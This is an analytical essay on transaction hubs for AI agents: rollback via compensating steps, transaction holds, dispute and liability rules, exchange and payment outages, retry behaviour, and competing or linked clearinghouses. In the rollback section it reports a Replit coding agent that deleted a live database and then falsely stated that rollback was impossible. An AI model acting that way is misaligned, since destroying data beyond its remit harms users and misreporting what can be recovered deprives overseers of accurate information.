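Computer scientists met this problem in long-running database jobs. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a job into smaller steps, each with a compensating transaction that offsets it. They called the whole sequence a saga. If the steps are *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ and the third fails, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

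*T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁.

An agent undoes steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If it cancels a venue before it cancels the caterer, the caterer may turn up at a building that someone else has hired.

Suppose a company wants an outside analysis of its customers and uses agents from three suppliers:

1. The first agent reserves $400 of computing time, with free cancellation.
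2. The second buys a $1,000 licence for market data, with a 10% cancellation fee.
3. The third sends the records of 2,000 customers to an analyst.

If the third agent hasn't sent anything yet when it finds that the analyst has closed, the company cancels the licence and then the computing time. The company gets back $1,300 and loses the $100 fee.

Now suppose the third agent sends the records to the wrong analyst. The procedure starts with *C*₃, which can only be a request to delete them. The company can then cancel the licence and the computing time as before, so its recorded loss is again $100, but a stranger has the records of 2,000 people. A hub that measured its success by the money it returned would count both cases as equally well resolved.

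The irreversible step should therefore come last. Suppose each of the other two steps independently fails 5% of the time. If the company sent the records first, it would disclose them needlessly in 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%, of cases. Sending them last prevents these disclosures. The best time for a final check of the recipient is also just before sending.

Compensation can itself go wrong. A refund request may get no answer, and if the agent repeats it, the seller might pay twice. Each compensation therefore needs an identifier that lets the seller recognise a repeat. Other people can also act on a step before anyone undoes it. This is similar to the stock market's hedging problem.

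Suppose a seller's agent offers 100 hours of computing time at $2 an hour when the market price is $4. A reseller's agent buys them and promises them to a customer at $2.50, for a profit of $50. If the hub cancels only the first sale, the reseller has to buy replacement hours at $4 and loses $150. Cancelling the second sale as well would protect the reseller but let down the customer, who may have made plans that depend on the hours. The hub would have to follow the chain until it reached someone who had not yet relied on the deal.

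### Rollback systems for AI agents

Tests of rollback for AI agents have mostly involved computer systems under one organisation's control. Stratus, which researchers at the University of Illinois and IBM published in 2025, uses several agents to repair faults in cloud services. If a repair makes the service worse, the system undoes it and tries another. On two sets of test faults, Stratus succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier agents. Being able to undo repairs made the agents more useful as well as safer, because they could try a repair without knowing that it would work.

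The design avoids commands it cannot undo and keeps other agents from changing the system during a repair. A marketplace could hardly do either, since its members trade constantly and many of their actions are irreversible.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) tested a simpler method, which saves a copy of the files before a coding agent acts. The prototype restored the earlier state after every failed action in its tests and added about 1.8 seconds, or 14.5%, to each transaction. Files are easy to restore, but a saved copy can't undo an action such as emailing one of them to a customer.

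Atomix, a 2026 system for agents' use of tools, delays outside effects until it is safe to proceed. It records those it can't delay so that it can compensate for them if the task fails. This improved the agents' success rate in tests with deliberately introduced faults. Atomix comes closest to what a hub would need, but it can compensate for an effect only if the outside service provides a way to do so.

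An agent's account of what it can undo is unreliable. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted investor Jason Lemkin's live database and then wrote that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. It would be worse for an agent to say an action could be undone when it couldn't, so a hub should rely on the seller's signed terms to determine whether a transaction can be reversed, and test this where it can.

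### Holding a transaction or reversing it later

A hub could instead hold each transaction for a while before making it final. During the hold, the seller doesn't deliver and the money doesn't move, so cancelling is easy and nobody can pass anything on. But the hold delays every transaction, even though only the mistaken ones need to be reversed.

Let *e* be the share of transactions that are mistaken, *f* the share of those mistakes that someone catches during the hold, *r* the cost of reversing one afterwards and *c* the cost of delaying one transaction. If cancelling during the hold costs nothing, holding is cheaper when

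*e* × *f* × *r* > *c*.

Suppose holding an order for an hour costs 2 cents, the hold catches 60% of mistakes, and a later return costs $15. The hold is worthwhile if more than about one order in 450 is mistaken. If the mistake is instead an irreversible disclosure that does $5,000 of harm, the hold is worthwhile if more than one in 150,000 is mistaken. This favours completing a cheap reservation instantly but holding a disclosure of data, even if the agent is very reliable.

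The hold is useful only if someone checks for mistakes while it lasts. For a purchase that takes a second, software would usually have to do the checking, and people would examine only what it flags. RAILS has a related arrangement, in which a settlement stays provisional until the appeal period ends.

### Who should decide, and who should pay

The hub's staff could apply fixed thresholds to obvious errors, such as a price ten times the posted one. Disputes that need judgment should go to people with no money at stake, like those on the NYSE's appeal panel. If the hub guarantees transactions, someone outside it should decide whether to cancel them, because the guarantee gives the hub a reason to cancel transactions that would lose it money. The time limit should start when someone could have noticed the mistake, since a principal may not look at an agent's purchases for days. After settlement,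 ordering a payment in the other direction would be safer than erasing the transaction. FINRA's rule already prevents it from cancelling a series of trades that were based on a single piece of false information once they have reached their settlement date.

The principal whose agent made the mistake should normally pay for undoing it, including what the other side lost by relying on the deal. In the computing example, the seller would gain $200 if the hub cancelled its underpriced sale, but the reseller would need $200 in compensation to buy replacement hours and still earn its $50. If the seller has to pay that compensation, neither side gains from cancelling, so the hub might as well let the sale stand. If the reseller had not yet promised the hours to anyone, the hub could cancel at little cost to either side. A reseller that obviously knew the price was a mistake has a weaker claim to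 its profit.

This rule would also give companies a reason to test their agents, which free cancellation would weaken. But the rule would be harsh on consumers, who can't test the agents they use, so in their case the agent's provider should pay first. If the hub is at fault for the loss, the hub should pay, and it should set aside money for this before it opens.

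## What happens when the hub stops working

A hub that handles every transaction correctly can also cause losses when it goes down, because agents that have to use it cannot trade until it is working again. CCPs rarely run out of money, but the computers behind exchanges and payment systems fail more often.

### Six outages

| Outage | Cause | Length | What stopped | What people could still use |
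|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange, July 2015 | Software fault | Over 3½ hours | Trading on that exchange | Other exchanges trading the same shares |
| Tokyo Stock Exchange, October 2020 | Broken storage device and failed switch to its backup | The whole trading day | Share trading | Little, as the exchange's off-auction system went offline too |
| ION, January 2023 | Ransomware | Nearly a week before firms began to reconnect | Software for processing derivatives trades | Processing by hand |
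| T2, euro payments between banks, February 2025 | Hardware defect | About 7 hours | Transfers between banks | A queue for later processing |
| UPI, Indian mobile payments, April 2025 | Flood of status queries | Nearly 5 hours | Many payments | Cash and cards |
| CME, November 2025 | Overheated data centre | Over 10 hours | Futures and options trading | Some brokers' own price estimates |

The New York halt did little harm because investors could buy the same shares on other exchanges, and trades on all of them settle through one clearinghouse. But a trader who opens a futures position at CME normally has to close it there. During CME's outage, brokers withdrew products or used internal price estimates, according to *What the CME Outage Teaches Us About Modern Markets* (Liimatainen, 2025). *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients* (Clancy, 2025) reported that some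 clearing firms turned customers away. Agents under a mandate with only one approved hub would also be unable to switch to another during an outage.

### The backup in Tokyo

On 1 October 2020, a backup storage device at the Tokyo exchange failed to take over when the other device broke. The two devices held files that many of the exchange's servers needed, and if one failed, the other was supposed to take over within 30 seconds. According to Japan Exchange Group's *Investigation Report* (2020), by a committee of the company's independent directors, a memory card in the first device failed at 7:04 a.m., and the device sent the second one a message reporting the fault. On older models with the same setting, the second device would have taken over 15 seconds after the first stopped communicating. The manufacturer had since changed the design so that, under this setting, the message prevented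 the takeover.

The manual still described the old behaviour. The exchange and its supplier, Fujitsu, had successfully tested the backup by cutting off the regular signals between the devices, but they never tested it with a device that reported its own failure.

Staff then tried to stop the market before it opened at 9:00. The exchange had three ways to do this, including one for emergencies, but all three needed files on the broken device. At 8:54 staff cut the network connection to brokers instead. The matching software kept running, and at 9:00 it executed orders that had come in since 8:00. Some of the results went out to data users for about a minute, and the exchange had to declare those results invalid.

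Technicians got the second device working at 9:26, less than two and a half hours after the first fault, but trading did not resume until the next day. If the exchange had reconnected, brokers would have received notices of the invalid trades. Restarting the system would have wiped the morning's orders, which brokers' own systems would still have shown as live. The contingency plan required brokers accounting for at least half of trading value to be ready, and the exchange judged that too few would be. Tokyo Stock Exchange (2020) acknowledged that it had no plan for halting trading without the storage device and no rule for resuming after such a halt.

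The committee placed most of the blame on Fujitsu, which had supplied the manual. But in an order reproduced by Markets Media, Japan's financial regulator also faulted the exchange for misunderstanding how the device worked. A hub would still have to test the equipment it buys.

A hub for agents would need a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its own files, and a rule for orders still waiting when it fails. The exchange company ICE applied such a rule when a fault closed some of its markets in November 2026. According to the notice copied in Pingoru's *Intercontinental Exchange* (2026), all unexecuted orders in those markets lapsed, and traders had to reactivate them when the markets reopened. An agent that missed the notice might wait indefinitely for an order that no longer existed.

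A common format for outage notices would help. In October 2026, the FIX Trading Community, which maintains messaging standards for securities trading, published recommended practices for announcing outages (Jakubowski, 2026, *FIX Trading Community sets standards for market outage communications*).

### Failures outside the hub

CME's markets depended on a data centre near Chicago owned by another company, CyrusOne. The cooling system there was overloaded because staff and contractors did not follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). CyrusOne first told its clients about emerging problems at 4:19 a.m., according to a confidential report described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME announced the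 halt at 8:41 p.m. local time the same day, in a one-line email quoted by Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025). CyrusOne has since installed more backup cooling.

ION is even further from what traders think of as the market. It sells software that clearing firms use to process trades after they are made. Ransomware disabled it on 31 January 2023, affecting 42 of ION's clients. Insurance Journal's *The Hack That Upended Derivatives Trading Spurs Calls for Action* (2023) describes how firms that normally handled hundreds of billions of dollars of trades a day had to process them manually. The CFTC told firms that could not complete their daily reports to submit best estimates and correct them later. More than a month after the attack, the agency was still catching up on its weekly report of traders' positions.

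A break-in is harder to recover from than a broken machine. A backup that continuously copies the hub's records will also copy any records that an attacker has changed. Customers have to decide when it is safe to reconnect, and according to FinanceFeeds' *FIA's Walt Lukken announces Cyber Risk Taskforce after ION Markets ransomware*, FIA was helping firms with this after 6 February. A hub for agents would probably hold mandates and the means to identify thousands of agents. If an attacker might have copied the secret keys that agents use to sign orders, the hub would have to reject those keys and the principals would have to issue new ones. Replacing the keys could take days, even if the servers were running again within an hour.

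Separate networks can also fail together if they share a supplier. In April 2026, shops across Poland had trouble accepting Visa, Mastercard and the local mobile system BLIK, according to Gazeta Prawna's *Paraliż płatności w Polsce. Klienci nie mogą zapłacić kartą ani BLIKIEM*. Polcard, which operates payment terminals, confirmed technical problems but gave no cause. If the terminals were at fault, accepting all three gave a shop less protection than it seemed to.

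A fault at one large member can look like a fault at the hub. On 16 November 2026, customers of several US banks reported delays on Zelle, a network for sending money between bank accounts. Zelle was working, but JPMorgan Chase had a software bug that held up its own transactions, according to Associated Press' *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (2026). Other banks' customers had trouble mainly when they dealt with Chase. A hub for agents should publish which members are unreachable, so that agents don't stop using the hub when only one member is down.

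Agents also depend on the AI service that runs them. A Microsoft outage that began four days before the one at Chase disrupted Microsoft's Copilot assistant, email and meeting software. If many companies' agents ran on a service that failed like this, they could all stop responding partway through their transactions while the hub kept working normally. The hub would need to cancel unfinished orders after a time limit and release any money reserved for them.

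### How much downtime to expect

Suppose every order needs a registry to identify the agent, a gateway to check the order and a payment service to move the money. Each works 99.95% of the time, and they fail independently. All three are available for

0.9995³ ≈ 0.9985

of the time, so agents cannot trade for about 0.15% of the year, or 13 hours. With ten such services in a row, it would be about 44 hours.

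For comparison, Singapore's central bank expects banks to limit unscheduled downtime of critical systems to four hours in any 12 months, according to HeadTopics' *DBS Payment and Login Issues on March 19, 2026*. That is about 99.95% availability. Three services that each nearly met this standard would together miss it by a wide margin.

A backup reduces downtime much less if it shares the hub's weaknesses. In October 2026, a network fault at Nasdaq's data centre in New Jersey disrupted both its primary and secondary data feeds, because both came from that building. The Korea Times' *Nasdaq reports network disruption, US equities data feeds impacted* (2026) reports that Nasdaq told clients to switch to a feed from Chicago.

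Suppose a hub and its backup are each down 0.1% of the time, which is nearly nine hours a year. If their failures were completely independent, both would be down together for 0.001², or about 32 seconds a year. Now suppose that a tenth of each one's downtime comes from causes that hit both. The shared causes take out the pair 0.01% of the time, and coincidences between the remaining faults add 0.0009²:

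0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.000101.

The pair is now down for about 53 minutes a year, and only 26 seconds of that comes from separate faults that happen to overlap. Halving the time each member of the pair loses to its own separate faults would save 19 seconds a year, while halving the time lost to shared causes would save 26 minutes.

The calculation assumes that the backup always takes over. If the switch to the backup fails, as it did in Tokyo, one time in ten, and each of those outages runs its full length, the pair loses another 47 minutes a year. Testing the switch can therefore be worth nearly as much as removing all the shared causes.

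Software updates are a common cause of shared failures. The euro payment system T2 went down for about 40 minutes on 6 July 2026, a week after a similar outage, and the European Central Bank (ECB) traced both to the same update, according to The Paypers' *ECB's T2 payment system hit by second outage* (2026). A hub could keep its backup on the old version until the new one has run safely for a while. It could do the same with any AI model it uses to check orders.

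### The two-hour standard

Under the international standards that central banks and securities regulators published in 2012, operators of CCPs and large payment systems should plan to have their critical systems running again within two hours of a disruption, and to complete settlement by the end of the day even in extreme circumstances. These are planning targets, and operators can still miss them.

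T2, the euro area payment system that settles more than €3 trillion a day, broke down in February 2025. The ECB first suspected the database, then found that the fault was in another piece of infrastructure. BusinessLIVE's *ECB’s multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025) reports that wages, pensions and welfare payments arrived late.

After a cyberattack, a quick restart can do more harm than a slow one. In 2016, the same international bodies issued guidance that kept the two-hour target but told operators to use judgment, so that resuming would not spread the damage. In Tokyo, the technicians nearly met a two-hour target, but brokers and the exchange could not agree quickly enough on which orders still existed. A hub for agents should therefore also have a target for how soon members can reconcile their records with its own.

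A two-hour outage is long for software that trades every second. Suppose a hub normally receives 10,000 data requests a second and can process at most 12,000. After two hours offline, it would have 72 million requests waiting. If new ones kept arriving at the usual rate, the hub could clear only 2,000 of the backlog each second, so catching up would take ten hours. Many of the requests would be worthless by then, such as those for that morning's weather readings. If each request carried an expiry time, the hub could discard expired ones and return to normal much sooner.

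Pratiksha Pathak of the payments consultancy RedCompass Labs, quoted in The Paypers, points out that overnight batches used to give banks time to absorb a glitch. With instant payments, a few minutes of disruption can hold up a chain of payments that depend on each other.

### When agents retry together

India's UPI payment system had an outage on 12 April 2025 when status queries from banks overwhelmed its central system, according to Kapronasia's *UPI outages in early 2025 indicate need for tighter controls and monitoring*. A bank can send a status query to check whether a payment went through when it gets no confirmation. That day, banks kept sending queries without waiting for responses, and a few also sent repeated queries about old payments. The system had limits on such queries, but a participant quoted in Business Standard's *UPI outages* (2025) said that nobody enforced them because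 the members were trusted partners.

The operator, the National Payments Corporation of India, then ordered banks to wait 90 seconds before the first query and to send no more than three within two hours. A bank that still has no answer must check the settlement files or use the dispute system. Kawale's *NPCI steps up UPI vigil to prevent future disruptions in core network* reports that the operator can restrict a bank's access, penalize it or stop it from signing up new customers. Banks must also queue and limit the queries their software sends automatically, according to CAalley.

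Agents could easily cause the same problem. Suppose a hub receives 1,000 orders a second, can handle 2,000, and stops responding for a minute. By the end of that minute, 60,000 orders are unanswered. If agents retry each one every ten seconds, the hub will receive 6,000 retries and 1,000 new orders a second when it restarts, three and a half times what it can handle. It might then spend much of its capacity on requests that agents have already given up on and sent again, and so stay overloaded.

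If the agents instead spread their retries randomly over five minutes, the retries would add only 200 requests a second, and the hub could handle everything. Randomness matters because agents built on the same software would otherwise all wait for the same interval and return together. The hub could also assign each agent a time to retry. It would have to enforce the limits from the start, because relying on trust achieved little in India.

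Retrying can also make an agent pay twice. During the Polish outage, some customers reported several charges after they tried again. When a fault delayed bank transfers in Slovakia in September 2026, the central bank asked customers not to resend payments, according to Refresher's *NBS hlási technickú poruchu*. An agent should be able to check whether the hub has an order before resending it, subject to the same limits on queries.

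### Whether to block or allow unchecked orders

When a gateway stops working, the firms connected to it can either hold every order (failing closed) or let orders through without its checks (failing open).

Suppose the gateway normally stops one order in 200, and each of those would have cost $50. Letting an order through unchecked then costs 25 cents on average, which may be less than the cost of delaying it for several hours. But the share of bad orders would rise during an outage, because thieves could save their attempts for one or try to cause one. If one order in ten were bad, the average cost would be $5. If the gateway's failure instead blocks all orders (failing closed), anyone who can bring it down can stop all trade.

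A small emergency allowance limits both problems. In the earlier example, a company's four agents shared a daily limit of $5,000. The hub could set aside $100 of that for each agent every morning and give the agent a signed permission to spend it if the hub fails. Even if all four agents used their allowances, the company would stay within its $5,000 without anyone needing the hub's running total. However, a seller cut off from the hub could not tell whether the agent had already spent the same $100 elsewhere. The hub should therefore make each allowance valid for only one seller and only until the end of the day.

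Few payment systems have a working fallback of this kind. In a survey of 25 central banks described in UA.News' *Over 70% of central banks concerned about payment disruptions*, only 8% said offline payments would be widely available if key payment systems failed for 24 hours. Where offline payments exist, they often cover only urgent purchases such as food, medicine and fuel.

### A fallback for each kind of transaction

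Part of a market can keep working if some transactions have a separate route. On 4 May 2026, Hungarian transfers above 20 million forints got stuck, while smaller ones went through on the country's instant payment system, according to Gondola's *Késhetnek a fizetések Magyarországon*. A hub for agents could also handle transactions differently depending on how much harm a delay or mistake would do. The entries below are judgments about typical cases.

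| Transaction | While the hub is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metered data | Buy from the usual seller within the emergency allowance | A mistake costs little, and late data may be useless |
| Ordinary retail order | Queue it with an expiry time | A delay rarely does much harm |
| Urgent medicine | A person orders directly from a known supplier | Waiting could be worse than a wrong order |
| Software task already under way | Keep working, but postpone acceptance and payment | The work does not need the hub until delivery |
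| Disclosure of customer data | Block it | Nobody can undo it |
| Stopping an agent | Allow it through a separate system | The stop has to work when the hub does not |

If routing through the hub were mandatory, the law would have to permit these exceptions, since a company that bought data directly during an outage would otherwise break the rules. But a company that wanted to avoid the hub could falsely claim it had been unable to connect. The regulator should define in advance what counts as an outage and have someone other than the hub's members check that those conditions are met. Companies could keep signed records of what their agents did during the outage and submit them once the hub was back, as the CFTC let firms correct their estimates after the attack on ION.

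## Competing hubs and links between hubs

If agents could use a second hub, they could keep transacting during an outage at the first. But splitting transactions between hubs also separates debts that could otherwise cancel out. Suppose a company owes $80,000 at one hub, while another hub owes it $100,000. If a single hub handled both debts, it would owe the company $20,000. With separate hubs, the company could lose $100,000 if the second hub failed, and the first would still require collateral for the $80,000.

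### What separate clearinghouses cost

Duffie and Zhu proved that in their model one joint CCP always nets better than separate CCPs for different classes of contract. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts a member is owed on two classes, negative if the member owes money. Its exposure to a joint CCP is max(*x* + *y*, 0). Its exposure to two separate CCPs is max(*x*, 0) + max(*y*, 0), which is never smaller and is larger whenever *x* and *y* have opposite signs.

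In their symmetric case, the classes are independent and equally risky. If two CCPs each clear one class, a member's total expected exposure is twice its exposure to either CCP. A joint CCP adds the two positions before measuring the exposure, so the standard deviation and the expected exposure are only √2 times those for one class. Separate clearing therefore creates 2/√2, or about 1.41, times as much expected exposure to CCPs as joint clearing does. With four classes, the factor is 2. As with bilateral netting, the difference shrinks if the classes tend to produce gains at the same time.

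A similar loss affects dollar interest-rate swaps, most of which clear at LCH in London or CME in Chicago. Dealers charge a higher fixed rate at CME than they pay at LCH. *The Cost of Clearing Fragmentation* (Benos, Huang and colleagues, 2022) attributes the difference to the cost of margin. US banks that lend at fixed rates pay the fixed rate on their swaps, like bank A, and clear at CME. The dealers on the other side offset the risk with foreign clients, who clear at LCH. A dealer's two positions cancel out, but each CCP holds only one of them and demands margin for it. Dealers recover the cost of that margin through the difference in rates.

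From January 2014 to June 2016, the gap averaged 1.7 hundredths of a percentage point and ranged from 0.95 to 3.62. On bank A's $10 million swap, the average gap would be $1,700 a year. The gap was wider when dealers had more collateral at LCH, and narrower when banks that could use either CCP did more of the trading. Both findings fit the explanation, though the researchers had no matching collateral data from CME. In 2019 the gap turned negative, possibly because US banks stopped hedging once interest rates began to fall. A shift in who wanted to buy and sell explains the change of sign more easily than one CCP being safer does.

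The paper's main estimate is that the gap cost clients who sold at LCH about $80 million a day. This is the lifetime cost of one day's trades, calculated by multiplying the gap by $48 billion of daily sales and an average contract length of 9.7 years. But clients who bought at LCH gained from the same low price. A footnote gives the cost based on clients' net sales as about $3 million a day, which is a better guide to what clients as a group lost.

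Many of these clients can't simply move to the other CCP. Most jurisdictions require at least some local firms to clear locally, and using a foreign CCP usually means setting up a branch abroad, which only the largest firms can afford.

### What rivals may compete on

Customers may still be better off paying for some duplication. A rival can charge lower fees or accept a new type of contract sooner, and it can serve as a backup for firms that belong to both CCPs.

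Competing hubs can also attract members by requiring less collateral. Suppose one hub requires $12 million of margin from a member and another requires $9 million. If collateral costs 3% a year, the member saves $90,000 a year by moving. If the member then defaults with losses of $12 million, the default fund and the hub's capital must cover the $3 million that its margin doesn't. The other members have a reason to object, since much of that money is theirs, but they may also like posting less margin.

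A hub that only checks agents' orders has even less reason to resist, because the losses fall on others. European law already sets a minimum for the price movements that CCPs' margin must cover. A mandate for agents could similarly set minimum checks and leave hubs to compete on fees, speed and service.

### How linked CCPs clear a share trade

In European share markets, members of rival CCPs can trade with each other through an arrangement called interoperability. Suppose A, a member of CCP I, sells shares to B, a member of CCP II. B buys from CCP II, CCP II buys from CCP I, and CCP I buys from A. Neither A nor B has to join the other's CCP, and each can net the trade against its other positions.

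The European Systemic Risk Board's *CCP interoperability arrangements* (2019) describes the collateral used in links between CCPs. Each CCP collects initial margin from its own member plus an extra amount for the link, and the CCPs post margin to each other until the trade settles, normally two days later. For ordinary shares, the two CCPs should ask each other for similar amounts, since the price can move against either side. European law forbids them to pay into each other's default funds, so that losses at one do not fall directly on the other. To make up for the missing contributions, they ask each other for more margin than they would ask of an ordinary member.

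The members pay for that margin, often in proportion to their ordinary margin and regardless of how much they use the link. They could also lose it if CCP I fails, because CCP II can keep the extra margin that CCP I passed on. CCP I's solvent members should still get their ordinary margin back.

If only B fails, CCP II completes the trade and bears any loss, and A is unaffected. The failure of CCP II is more dangerous. Suppose CCP I's members have sold shares worth €100 million to CCP II's members, and CCP II fails before settlement. CCP I still has to pay the sellers €100 million, but the shares now fetch only €90 million. If CCP I holds €8 million of margin from CCP II, the remaining €2 million comes from CCP I's capital and then from its default fund, through which its members would be paying for the failure of a CCP they never joined.

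CCPs fail much less often than members do. But the failure of a CCP that met the Cover 2 test would probably mean that at least three members had defaulted and markets were already in turmoil. Cutting the link would not fully isolate CCP I, because some banks belong to several CCPs and would carry the stress between them.

The ESRB reports that SIX x-clear, the Swiss CCP, held too little margin against one linked CCP at least once in a 12-month period and against another twice. A SIX manager writes in PostTrade 360 that SIX x-clear has a permanent fund for its obligations to linked CCPs, and that the fund should be enough even if another CCP or SIX x-clear's own two largest members defaulted.

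Linked CCPs also have less information than a single CCP would. CCP I knows that CCP II owes it shares or money, but not which of CCP II's members are responsible for the debt. The two could share their records, but ESRB assumes that competitors would refuse for legal and commercial reasons.

Many European exchanges have no such link and use "preferred clearing" instead, which sends a trade to a newer CCP only if both sides have chosen it, and otherwise to the established one. A newcomer therefore gains little business until many firms have joined it. In July 2026, the exchange group Cboe and four trade associations asked the EU to make links between significant share-clearing CCPs compulsory (Markets Media, *Industry Calls for Mandatory CCP Interoperability in Europe*, 2026). They argue that many firms still have to deal with several CCPs and cannot combine their collateral (The TRADE, *Cboe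 unites with European trade associations to advance mandatory CCP interoperability*). Cboe owns a CCP that would gain from the change. The proposal would go into a package of EU market laws, and Roux expected a committee vote on the package at the end of the year (*Market integration proposal committee vote in European Parliament due in December*, 2026).

### Why derivatives links are rare

In January 2019, Europe had five links between CCPs. Only one covered derivatives, and its exchanges soon announced that they would end the derivatives part of the link. No link anywhere covered privately traded derivatives such as bank A's swap.

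The main difficulty is how long trades stay open. If €50 million of share trades cross a link each day and settle after two days, about €100 million is open at any time. If the trades are five-year swaps instead, the total grows to about €62.5 billion over five years, before any netting. The amount at risk is much smaller than this notional sum, but each CCP could still become the other's largest exposure. A CCP can't easily reduce that exposure, because its size depends on what the members trade. The CCPs would also have to pass variation margin across the link every day. A CCP that paid its members before its partner paid it would need extra cash, but waiting would leave its members short.

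A default would also be harder to handle. Firms that gave up their membership because of the link would no longer have to bid for a failed member's swaps, so the CCP would have to sell more contracts to fewer buyers.

There is also little demand for links in derivatives. Exchanges pushed for links in shares because several CCPs wanted to clear the same security, whereas an exchange-traded future usually clears at one CCP. Large clearing members earn money by giving smaller firms access to several CCPs, and they could lose some of that business if CCPs linked. The ESRB adds that EU law was unclear about whether and how derivatives links could be approved.

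Most purchases by agents would finish quickly, so links between their hubs would be more like share clearing in this respect. A three-week software task would fall in between.

### An exchange for agents

*Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a hub that also finds the agent for a job. It models the hub on online advertising exchanges, which auction space on a web page in under a tenth of a second while the page loads.

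A user might ask for a business trip to Beijing for at most $3,000. One platform turns the request into a structured task with a budget, a deadline and quality requirements. The exchange sends the task to competing teams of agents and compares their bids on price, quality, time and risk. The winning team divides the work among its agents. The exchange handles payment and records how well the team performed. If too few teams are available for an auction, it assigns the job directly at a price based on past transactions.

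Another platform, for the agents' providers, uses standard tests, reviews by other agents and past results to check what the agents can do. Yang and colleagues call the competing teams Agent Hubs, but the exchange is the hub that matters for concentration because every job passes through it. It has no rival, and its failure would stop all the teams.

The proposal's simulation gives little reason to accept that dependence. Jobs assigned by the auction had an average quality score of 0.934, compared with 0.929 for random assignment, and three simpler methods scored slightly higher than the auction. The simulation also assumes that agents report their abilities honestly and know everything relevant about the task and one another, which removes most of the reasons to have a supervised hub. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real markets would be harder. Their design has no rules for disputes,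 losses caused by a wrongly admitted agent, or links between exchanges.

### One job across two hubs

Suppose two such exchanges, X and Y, set up a link. A company registered at X wants its payroll program repaired, and the best bid is $2,000 from a team registered at Y.

Y has tested the team and confirmed who runs it. X can check Y's signature on the team's profile, but repeating the tests for every job would cost too much, so X has to trust Y's decisions about whom to admit. The AGNTCY directory, which Singh and colleagues describe, has two features that would help. Any compatible registry can hold an identical copy of an agent's record, so X could still read the profile if Y's copy were offline. Operators can also restrict which other directories they connect to. But an unaltered copy may be out of date, and X needs to know whether Y has since expelled the team before it awards the job.

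Suppose the repaired program passes the agreed tests but calculates overtime incorrectly. This might count as a failure under X's rules but a success under Y's. If each hub applied its own rules, X would refund the $2,000 and have no claim on Y. Linked CCPs seldom have this problem because a share is the same on both sides of the link. The hubs would have to agree on one set of rules for jobs that cross the link, preferably applied by one panel, and show them to both parties before the bid.

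Y should cover the losses from a bad admission, because only Y could have prevented it. Suppose a team Y admitted is a fraud and takes $2,000 from each of 50 members of X, or $100,000 in total. If X holds a $60,000 deposit from Y and Y cannot pay more, X's members or its guarantee fund lose the other $40,000. X could prevent this by refusing new jobs with Y's teams once their unfinished jobs total $60,000. The deposit would also discourage Y from admitting almost anyone to collect fees. X could also test a random sample of Y's teams.

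If the exchanges were closed rivals, the company would have to register at Y to hire the team, and Y would decide everything. If there were only one exchange, no other institution would have a financial reason to check its admissions.

### Choosing among the three designs

The table compares the designs for agents. The entries are judgments about typical cases.

| | One hub | Rival closed hubs | Linked hubs |
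|---|---|---|---|
| Netting | Across all members | Only within each hub | Nearly as good for members, but the hubs owe each other |
| Visibility | Sees every transaction it handles | Each sees its own part | Each sees its own members and the other hub's total |
| Outage | Everything stops without a fallback | Agents registered at both can switch | The failed hub's agents and trade across the link stop |
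| Switching | Nowhere to go | Easy if registered at both, but debts and records stay behind | Easier, as an agent keeps its trading partners |

Netting can keep customers at a clearing house even when regulators want them to move. In 2019, European regulators asked firms to shift euro business from LCH in London to CCPs in the EU, but didn't require it. Benos and colleagues report that euro repos moved together, while euro swaps stayed. LCH netted the swaps against those in other currencies, so moving them would have raised firms' margin. It didn't net the repos across currencies, so firms lost nothing by moving them.

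For agents, a performance record could have a similar effect. A team with 500 successful jobs at one exchange would start with no record at another unless it could transfer its history.

Links between hubs make it easier to leave one, but can make the hubs less reliable as backups for each other. A firm that can trade with everyone through a link has less reason to join a second hub. At the Swiss exchange, only two of 18 general clearing members belonged to both SIX x-clear and LCH. If linked hubs are to back each other up, their members should keep a second registration ready and test it.

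A single hub is preferable when companies owe each other large sums in both directions for weeks, as they might if they sold computing time on credit. Netting these debts would be valuable, and a guarantor would need to see each company's total debts. The hub would still need a separate backup and a regulator to watch its fees.

Competing hubs with no links between them work well for prepaid data purchases, because there are no debts to net, a bad purchase costs little, and an agent could cheaply register with several hubs. The hubs should share a minimum set of checks and a running total of each principal's spending, so that a company's daily limit applies to its combined spending across all hubs.

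Links make the most sense for short transactions on common terms, especially if countries require their companies to use local hubs. A French company's agent could then order a laptop from a Japanese shop without registering in Japan. The hubs would have to keep the number of links small or use one standard agreement, because ten hubs that each negotiated with every other would need 45 agreements. For software tasks, the hubs could pass along bids, records and payments but leave guarantees to the seller's hub, at least until they had settled enough disputes to trust each other's decisions.

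## Who may connect, on what terms, and who profits

A company that a voluntary hub turns away can still do business directly or through another hub. If the law requires companies to use a hub and only one is approved, the same refusal shuts the company out of the market. Membership is then in effect a licence to do business, and the organisation that grants it may compete with the applicant.

### What a clearinghouse asks of its members

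A CCP has good reason to be selective, because its members cover one another's losses. It requires members to hold capital to absorb losses on their own trades, and it tests whether their systems can process trades and meet margin calls on time. Members must also pay into the default fund, refill it after a loss, and help take over a failed member's contracts.

The same requirements can keep out competitors. Before the post-crisis rules took effect, LCH's swap service in London admitted only firms with at least $5 billion of capital and a swap portfolio of at least $1 trillion. In 2011 the CFTC barred CCPs that clear swaps under its rules from requiring members to hold more than $50 million of capital. A CCP can still protect itself by limiting a small member's positions in proportion to the member's capital. EMIR similarly allows a CCP to restrict membership only to control its own risk.

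The requirements for connecting AI agents should depend on what the hub does. A hub that guarantees payments has to ask for money, but one that only checks orders needs proof of identity and working software and has no reason to ask developers for capital.

### Small developers as clients of large ones

Few clearing members take on clients, so a small bank may depend on a large one that competes with it for swap business. The large bank also learns the small bank's positions and can raise the fees it charges or end the arrangement. Since 2021, EU law has required members that offer client clearing to do so on fair and non-discriminatory terms, but it does not require them to accept any particular client. The EU had already exempted the smallest financial firms from the clearing duty in 2019, partly because they had trouble getting access to clearing.

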